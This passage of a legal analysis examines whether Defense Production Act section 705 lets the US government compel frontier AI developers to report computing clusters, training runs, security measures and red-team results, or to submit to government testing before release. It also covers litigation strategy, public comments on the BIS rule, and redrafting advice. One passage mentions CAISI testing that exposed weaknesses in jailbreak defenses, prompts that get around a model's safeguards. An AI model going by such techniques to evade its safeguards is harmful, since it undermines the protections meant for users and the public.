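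Confidentiality does not fully answer the objection. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that required charities to give the state the names of their major donors, although the state was supposed to keep the names private. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit relied on that case when it upheld an order blocking another California law, which required online businesses to write reports for the state on how their services might harm children. The judges thought the law made companies give opinions on a contested subject.

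BIS could reduce this risk by asking developers for records and existing test results. Requiring a developer to write its own assessment of how its model might harm the public would look more like the California report. Even then, a court might well decide that the government's interest in defense justified the requirement, so this is a weaker ground for a lawsuit than the limits in section 705 itself.

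### How a lawsuit would proceed

#### The cost of refusing

A company that refused to answer would risk prosecution. Section 705 caps the fine for willful refusal at $10,000, but a general federal sentencing law raises the maximum to $200,000 for an organization convicted of an offense of this grade. A frontier AI developer could easily pay either fine, but the possibility of a year in prison might well worry the executive who signed the refusal. If a court later upheld the demand, a sincere belief that it was unlawful might not be a defense.

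Instead of prosecuting, the Attorney General can ask a district court under section 706 to order a company to comply. A judge who issued such an order could enforce it with daily fines far larger than $10,000.

#### Complying under protest

When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic with a Title I order, Bullock thought the company would most likely comply under protest and immediately seek a temporary restraining order. Rozenshtein reports this view and adds that courts can sometimes grant such restraining orders within days.

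That plan is less attractive for an order to report than for an order to supply a product. A company that wins in court can stop supplying a product, but officials will already have read its report. A developer would do better to sue before its answers are due. Given how quickly the miners got their court order, the 30 days that BIS allowed for its detailed questions would have been enough time.

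If no ruling came in time, the developer could send the report with a written objection and continue the case. In *Church of Scientology of California v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court held that handing over records does not end a dispute, because a judge can still order the government to return or destroy its copies. A developer could also answer the questions about its clusters, withhold its red-team results and ask the court to rule only on those. This would focus the case on the demand the government would find hardest to defend, but the developer would still risk prosecution for withholding the results.

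#### Getting a restraining order

To get a temporary order, a company must show that it will probably win and that, without the order, it would suffer harm that a later judgment could not repair. The judge also weighs the harm to the government and the public interest. The miners relied partly on the cost of answering, which they could not have recovered from the government. BIS itself expected the AI reports to take each company hundreds of hours a year, so the government would have had difficulty arguing that the cost was trivial.

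Whether that cost counts as irreparable harm depends partly on where the company sues. Albright followed the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas and has held that unrecoverable compliance costs usually qualify. Judges elsewhere, including in Washington, D.C., have often found ordinary compliance costs insufficient. A developer in one of those courts would do better to stress the threat of prosecution and the danger that hackers could steal its answers. BIS itself called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to store it. The government would reply that theft was only a possibility.

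#### Who could sue

A developer that had received a mandatory questionnaire could clearly sue. A developer with firm plans for a training run above the threshold could also sue once a final rule applied to it. A think tank that only disapproved of the rule could not sue, because it would have nothing to report.

A trade association can sue for its members, as the Texas Blockchain Council did, so a company doesn't have to lead the challenge to an agency that also decides its export licenses. But the association usually has to identify at least one member that the rule would harm. Because so few companies are above the thresholds, officials could probably guess which one was behind the suit.

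A state might also be able to sue. The Act's definition of a "person" includes state agencies, so a public university with a large enough cluster would have to report it. That would give the state a more concrete complaint than the 20 attorneys general had when they wrote to object to Biden's order.

#### What a court could order

If a company won, a judge could block enforcement, strike out one question or set aside the whole regulation, but the company would not receive damages. The remedy affects companies that did not sue. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court sharply limited injunctions that protect people outside the case, but left open whether a judge can set aside a regulation for everyone under the Administrative Procedure Act. If BIS had used letters instead of a regulation, a victory by one developer might have helped only that developer.

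If a judge ruled against BIS on procedure, for example because it had the wrong clearance or had ignored important comments, BIS could often correct the mistake and issue the same questions again. To block the questions permanently, a company would need to win an argument based on section 705 or the Constitution.

### Why companies may have chosen not to sue

The comments on BIS's proposed rule suggest that industry disliked the reporting schedule more than it doubted the government's authority. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the country's largest business lobby, objected that BIS had not justified quarterly reports and asked for annual ones instead. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA 2024) made a similar complaint, warning of "significant operational burdens," but it supported the aims of Biden's order and recognized BIS's expertise as an important reason for giving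 it the job. SIIA probably would not have written that if it were preparing to argue that BIS had no power to act.

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), which had won the 2021 case about charity donors, called the rule an abuse of the Defense Production Act and asked BIS to withdraw it. It also argued that the rule would stifle innovation and threaten proprietary information. But the foundation does not train frontier models, so it would have needed a developer to join it in court.

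Other commenters wanted to change what the rule covered. Omaar, in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, warned that computation thresholds might miss capable models and burden open-source projects. Groups concerned with AI safety mostly wanted the government to learn more:

- The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* praised the reporting process as well designed.
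- Chaudhry (2024), in *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, asked on behalf of the Future of Life Institute for broader quarterly reports, a registry of large collections of chips and a confidential channel for developers' employees.
- IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed a voluntary channel for employees and outside parties.

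The voluntary channels would have been easy to defend, because section 705 limits only what the government can compel. The chip registry would have needed its own justification, and probably another round of public comment if BIS had tried to add it to the final rule.

Timing also discouraged a lawsuit. The January 2024 survey was a single request, so a lawsuit could do little for a company that had already answered it. The proposed quarterly reporting requirement would have been a better one to challenge, but courts do not review proposed rules, and BIS never issued a final one. The comment period closed less than four weeks before the presidential election, and Trump had promised to repeal Biden's order, so a developer that disliked the rule could wait for the result.

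After reading the published comments, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) also thought a court challenge was unlikely. It expected the reporting requirements to last unless the next administration changed course. The new administration soon did change course.

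## The checks applied to four possible orders

A President could send frontier AI companies a single questionnaire about their hardware, require regular reports on training, demand safety test results, or require government testing of each model before its release. A court would probably uphold the questionnaire and block the compulsory testing. It would uphold most of the training reporting requirement and probably part of the demand for safety test results.

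| Check | One-time cluster survey | Quarterly training reports | Test results and weight security | Compulsory testing before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words of section 705 | Clear fit | Fit, apart from "other information" | Fit, if the company already has the information | Mention inspection, but not testing or delay |
| National defense | Easy to show | Easy for capacity, harder for safety | Good for security, weak for pathogens | Good only for models the military uses |
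| Past surveys | Very similar | Similar subject, new schedule | Similar for security only | No known precedent |
| Uses of the Act since 2020 | Slight help | Slight help | Slight help | Slight help |
| Unauthorized regulation | No | Mostly no | Possibly, for test results | Yes |
| Procedure | Simple | Needs public comment and a new clearance | Must avoid duplicating government tests | Probably needs a warrant if the company refuses |
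| Likely result | Government wins | Government mostly wins | Each side wins something | Company wins |

These results assume that section 705 is in force when each duty falls due.

### A one-time survey of computing clusters

Suppose BIS wrote to every organization it believed to own a cluster above 10^20 operations per second, and asked where the cluster was, how powerful it was and who used it. The government's best legal basis would be the sentence in section 705 on industry studies, because the survey would measure what American industry can supply. Officials who might have to allocate computing power in a crisis would need the same facts.

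A judge would also recognize the survey as routine. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, counts 17 assessments under section 705 between 2018 and 2024, or more than two a year.

The weakest point would be the coverage of clusters abroad. BIS's 2024 draft in the Federal Register applied to any entity organized under American law, "including foreign branches", so an American company would have had to report a cluster it owned in Norway. Section 705 refers to studies of the "United States industrial base". The government could argue that an American company's foreign clusters add to what it can supply, but this is less obvious than it is for a cluster in Texas. BIS could ask about foreign clusters in a separate question, which a judge could strike out without affecting the rest.

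Commerce would also have to check whether another agency already had adequate data. A list of data centers and their electricity use would not be enough, because it would not show how fast the chips were or how the owner had connected them.

A court would almost certainly make companies answer the survey. BIS could use its standing clearance, and the survey would set no conditions for building or using a cluster.

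### Quarterly reports on large training runs

BIS's 2024 proposed rule asked for several kinds of information, some with much better legal support than others.

| What a company would report | What it mainly concerns | Legal support |
|---|---|---|
| Current and planned training runs above 10^26 operations | Capacity | Strong |
| Location and power of large clusters | Capacity | Strong |
| Who owns and holds the model weights | Capacity | Strong |
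| Protection of the training process and the weights | Capacity and safety | Fairly strong |
| Tests of reliability | Capacity and safety | Fairly strong |
| Tests of hacking ability | Safety | Moderate |
| Tests of help with biological weapons, influence on events, and self-replication | Safety | Weak |
| Steps taken after the tests | Safety | Depends on the test |
| "Other information" | Undefined | Weak |

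The government's best argument is that it must know how many companies can build these models before it can decide whether to support more of them. That justifies the questions about training runs and clusters. It also justifies asking who holds the weights, because anyone with a copy can run the model and could supply it to others.

The safety questions are the weakest point, and a challenger could quote BIS's explanation of them. BIS wrote that the answers would help it determine whether investments were needed, including "to ensure that adequate safeguards are in place" against theft and misuse. Section 705 lets officials find out whether safeguards are adequate, but not require companies to improve them. The government could reply that BIS meant paying for safeguards, which Title III might allow. That is a fair reading, but a future notice should state that meaning explicitly.

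The draft was also too broad. It required notice of "any AI model training run" above the threshold, although the listed questions concerned dual-use foundation models. A film studio training a video generator above the threshold would have had to notify BIS even if none of those questions applied to its model.

Arguing hardship would not help a challenger much. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) describes the burden as roughly five companies each sending an email every few months. That leaves out the detailed questions that would have followed, but BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours a year for all the companies together is still small for frontier developers. The paper adds that no AI company subject to the rule objected to the basic idea in its comments. OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes to the nature and frequency of the reports and stressed that the government must handle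 them securely. Their comments do not settle whether the rule was lawful, but they would make it harder to argue in court that the burden was unbearable.

A court would probably uphold the questions about training, clusters, ownership and security, even if BIS asked them every quarter. It would probably block the question about biological weapons unless BIS explained what it might need industry to supply in response. It might let the "other information" item stand until BIS used it to ask something improper. A judge could also send the whole rule back to BIS before ruling on any of these items, because BIS planned to rely on a clearance for one-time surveys.

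### Red-team results and the protection of model weights

Suppose a President dropped the questions about capacity and demanded only red-team results and a description of how each developer protects its weights. This order would be shorter than the quarterly rule but harder to defend. In the quarterly rule, the safety questions were part of a wider study of who could supply AI. Without the capacity questions, BIS would have trouble explaining what industry it was studying or why.

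The government would have its strongest case for the questions about security, since even Mehra expects courts to defer to an order about security vulnerabilities. But the order could require a developer only to describe its protections, not to improve them.

A requirement to report hacking test results has a reasonable chance of passing the checks, because the definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure. The case for requiring pathogen test results is again the weakest.

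The condition about existing data would matter more here than for the cluster survey or the training reports. Commerce already has a testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to Egan and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed accounts in September 2025 of their work with CAISI and its British counterpart. Both companies said the work had revealed weaknesses in their defenses against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic also credited the two institutes with strengthening its security and monitoring.

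Either company could therefore argue that Commerce already had adequate data about its models. Commerce could reply that CAISI sees only what companies choose to share, and that they can stop sharing. CAISI also received only $10–20 million in fiscal year 2025, so it probably could not collect adequate data on every frontier developer. These are good replies to a developer that has never worked with CAISI, but if a developer has, Commerce would do better to request only results that CAISI lacks.

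A court would probably enforce the security questions and block the one about pathogens. Its ruling on the hacking tests would depend on whether the government had connected them to a study of industry, for example by asking whether American firms could supply enough cyber defenses.

### Compulsory government testing before release

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Trump administration then considered a "review system" in which developers would give the government "first access" to new models. That May, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in *Kicking the Tires* that the President probably could not force developers to take part.

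#### Ball and Frazier's argument

Ball and Frazier consider all three titles of the Defense Production Act. They accept that Title VII lets Commerce gather information and assess the industrial base. But they call the title a "potpourri" of provisions meant to help administer the Act, and think using it to govern frontier models would go well beyond its marginal role. They read it as letting officials take testimony and inspect books, records and properties to find weak points in supply chains. They conclude that compelled disclosure of a model "does not fit neatly into any DPA authorities".

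The conclusion is sound, but the point about Title VII does little to support it. A provision in a miscellaneous title can still be powerful. Title VII also contains the power to block foreign takeovers, which Mehra describes as broad. The limits that matter are in section 705 itself, which restricts the purposes of an inquiry and the tools officials can use.

Ball and Frazier also write that Biden used the Act to require AI model testing, but the 2023 requirement covered only reports. The mistake slightly weakens their case, because it suggests there is a precedent for compulsory testing when there is none.

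The Institute for Law & AI seems to disagree with them, since its memorandum names the Act among the most promising existing authorities for overseeing frontier AI. But the memorandum compares the Act with other existing laws and considers tracking and licensing as well as testing, so the Act could be the best law available and still not allow this order.

#### Whether a model is "property" that officials may inspect

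The government's best textual argument, which Ball and Frazier do not consider, is based on the President's power under section 705 to inspect the "premises or property" of any person. A company's model is its property in the ordinary sense. Reading billions of parameters would tell an official almost nothing, so the only useful way to inspect a model is to run it.

The Agriculture Department's regulations under the Act give this argument a little support. The eCFR text treats subpoenas, demands for information and inspection authorizations as separate tools, and lets a subpoena require "physical objects or property" as well as documents. At least one department therefore thinks section 705 covers more than documents. But the regulations do not mention testing, and model weights are not much like physical objects.

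The argument might persuade a court to let officials watch a developer run its model, or try the model themselves at the developer's offices, to check a report about its reliability. Compulsory testing would go further in several ways:

- Testing can create information that did not exist before. An official inspecting a car factory may look at the cars, but crash-testing one is a different exercise.
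- Inspecting property does not include taking it away. Section 705 lets a company keep its documents where they are if it provides a certified copy or signs an agreement about their contents. That works for a ledger, but a copy of a model's weights is as useful as the original.
- The inspection must still help officials administer the Act or study industry. Deciding whether the public should have access to a model does neither.
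- Section 705 does not let officials delay a release, so a developer could release its model while the tests were still going on.

The last point is the most serious, because the reason for testing before release is to act on the results in time.

Inspections would also be awkward to enforce. The U.S. Code lets a court enforce a section 705 subpoena by ordering testimony or documents, but that provision does not mention inspections. The government could probably use section 706 instead, which allows a court order to enforce any provision of the Act.

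#### Whether Title I could fill the gap

The government might instead try to obtain a model through Title I by placing a priority order for access to it. But as Rozenshtein explains, priority normally means faster access to a product that other customers can already buy, and an unreleased model is usually not for sale.

Mythos was unusual because Anthropic had already given the model to selected private organizations, so the government could have argued that it was asking for an existing service. Even then, the government would have been a customer with early access. It could have tested the model if the contract allowed, but it would not have gained the power to stop Anthropic from releasing it.

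A court would probably block a general order for compulsory testing, whether or not it applied the major questions doctrine. A much narrower order would have a better chance. It could require a developer to let officials examine a model that the armed forces already used. The examination would take place at the developer's offices and would not delay anyone else's access to the model.

#### How far the argument reaches the other orders

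Ball and Frazier's argument doesn't rule out the cluster survey, which would be used to find the supply problems that they think section 705 covers. They would require a direct connection to a specific defense effort or to the domestic industrial base. Most of the quarterly rule would also meet that requirement, because its questions about training runs, clusters and ownership all concern the industrial base.

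The argument is stronger against the demand for red-team results, because a test showing that a model helps novices make a pathogen does not reveal a weak point in a supply chain. The questions about weight security are an intermediate case, because they concern a supplier's reliability.

### Mehra's three conditions

Mehra proposes three conditions that a revised AI order would have to meet:

1. a concrete nexus between the order and national defense capabilities;
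2. a focus on specific, identifiable threats;
3. measures tied to tangible defense needs.

The nexus condition adds little to what section 705 already requires. A demand that helps officials administer the Act or assess what industry can do for national defense already meets the condition.

Mehra's condition about threats requires more than the statute does. An industry study assesses capabilities, which officials can do without naming an enemy or a danger. BIS's 2026 survey of industrial 3D printing asked why manufacturers were slow to adopt a useful technology. Taken literally, the condition would cast doubt on that survey and many like it. Mehra's own examples, such as mining rare earth minerals for military technology, show a specific defense need more clearly than a specific threat.

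Mehra's condition about tangible needs is also too strict if it means each report must lead to a concrete defense outcome. Officials often conduct a study to find out whether they need to act. A milder condition, that officials explain which defense decision the answers could affect, would be close to what section 705 already requires.

If applied strictly, Mehra's conditions would favor different orders than section 705 does. Questions about protecting weights from foreign spies would fit the conditions well because they concern an identified threat. The cluster survey fits the text of section 705 better than any of the other orders, but it would fit Mehra's conditions less well unless the government also described a likely shortage or attack.

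The conditions are also too lenient, because they cover an order's purpose but not the power it uses. An order requiring tests of whether models can attack military networks could meet all three conditions and still exceed section 705.

The conditions are therefore more useful as advice to drafters than as a test of legality. An order that met all three would be easier to defend, as long as it asked only for information.

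### How redrafting would strengthen the quarterly rule

#### A stated defense purpose

A new rule should name the defense programs that use or plan to use large AI models, the officials who will read the reports, and the decisions the reports could affect. For example, the Defense Department might need to know whether enough developers could supply a secure model for analyzing intelligence.

The first finding in Congress' *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (1950), as later amended, is that the country's security depends on industry's ability to supply the national defense and to prepare for "military conflicts, natural or man-caused disasters, or acts of terrorism". The rule could also cite this finding to help justify questions about attacks on infrastructure. But a finding gives officials no new power, so the rule would still have to explain what they might need from industry.

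#### An end date and fewer notices

The 2024 draft had no end date. A rule that lasted two years and ended with a published assessment would look much more like an industry study. BIS could renew it if the assessment showed a continuing need.

The rule should also say what happens if the Defense Production Act lapses. The simplest option is to suspend the reporting requirement until Congress renews the Act. Drafters could also cite section 4818 of Title 10 as a backup, but only for questions connected to the chapters of that title listed in the U.S. Code.

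BIS could require notices every six months instead of every quarter without losing much information. Under the draft, each quarterly notice covered the next six months, so companies would have reported many planned runs twice. A run planned well ahead for September, for example, would have appeared in both the April and July notices. With the longer interval, BIS would get no advance warning of runs planned and started between notices, but it would still learn about them afterward. The change would partly address the complaints about frequency while keeping the reports more current than an annual survey.

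#### A finding that the data are unavailable elsewhere

Commerce would need to explain, question by question, why existing government data were inadequate. That is harder now than it was in 2024, because the government has reached several voluntary arrangements with AI companies:

- By July 2026 it was negotiating voluntary standards for releasing advanced models, building on an executive order from June, as Stan (2026), in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*, reported.
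- The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing models in August but had still not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.
- On December 3, officials and company leaders agreed on deadlines for carrying out a nonbinding accord. Companies were to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

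None of these arrangements automatically satisfies or defeats the condition. Test results that a company gives to Commerce are data from an agency, but an audit report that stays with the company is not. The unpublished framework could be somewhat embarrassing for the government in court, because a judge might ask what information companies already provide under it.

Commerce should also ask the White House what information it has. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the Commerce Department's AI center were reporting informally to a White House office. The center has apparently been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

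State filings are less of an obstacle. According to Winter and Bullock, the laws in California and New York mainly require companies to publish the kind of safety documents they already produced voluntarily. They also think states generally lack the capacity to handle more detailed reports securely. Commerce could therefore explain fairly easily why the state filings contain too little information about planned training runs or the security of weights.

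Egan and colleagues recommend that the White House science office plan for mandatory reporting in case voluntary sharing proves inadequate, and that the government consider whether the Defense Production Act is the right authority for it. Following that advice would also help the government in court. If officials first recorded which companies had declined to share what information, they would have good evidence that it was unavailable elsewhere.

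#### Fewer items

BIS should delete the "other information" item and limit the notices to dual-use foundation models. It should keep the questions about training runs, clusters, ownership and security. It should ask for red-team results only from tests that companies have already run and that bear on a defense use or on protecting infrastructure.

The rule should keep the question about pathogens only if the government can connect it to something it might need industry to supply, such as vaccines or sensors. Otherwise, CAISI could ask developers to share those results voluntarily. Dropping the question would make the rule much easier to defend in court, but a developer could then refuse to share the results that worried officials most.
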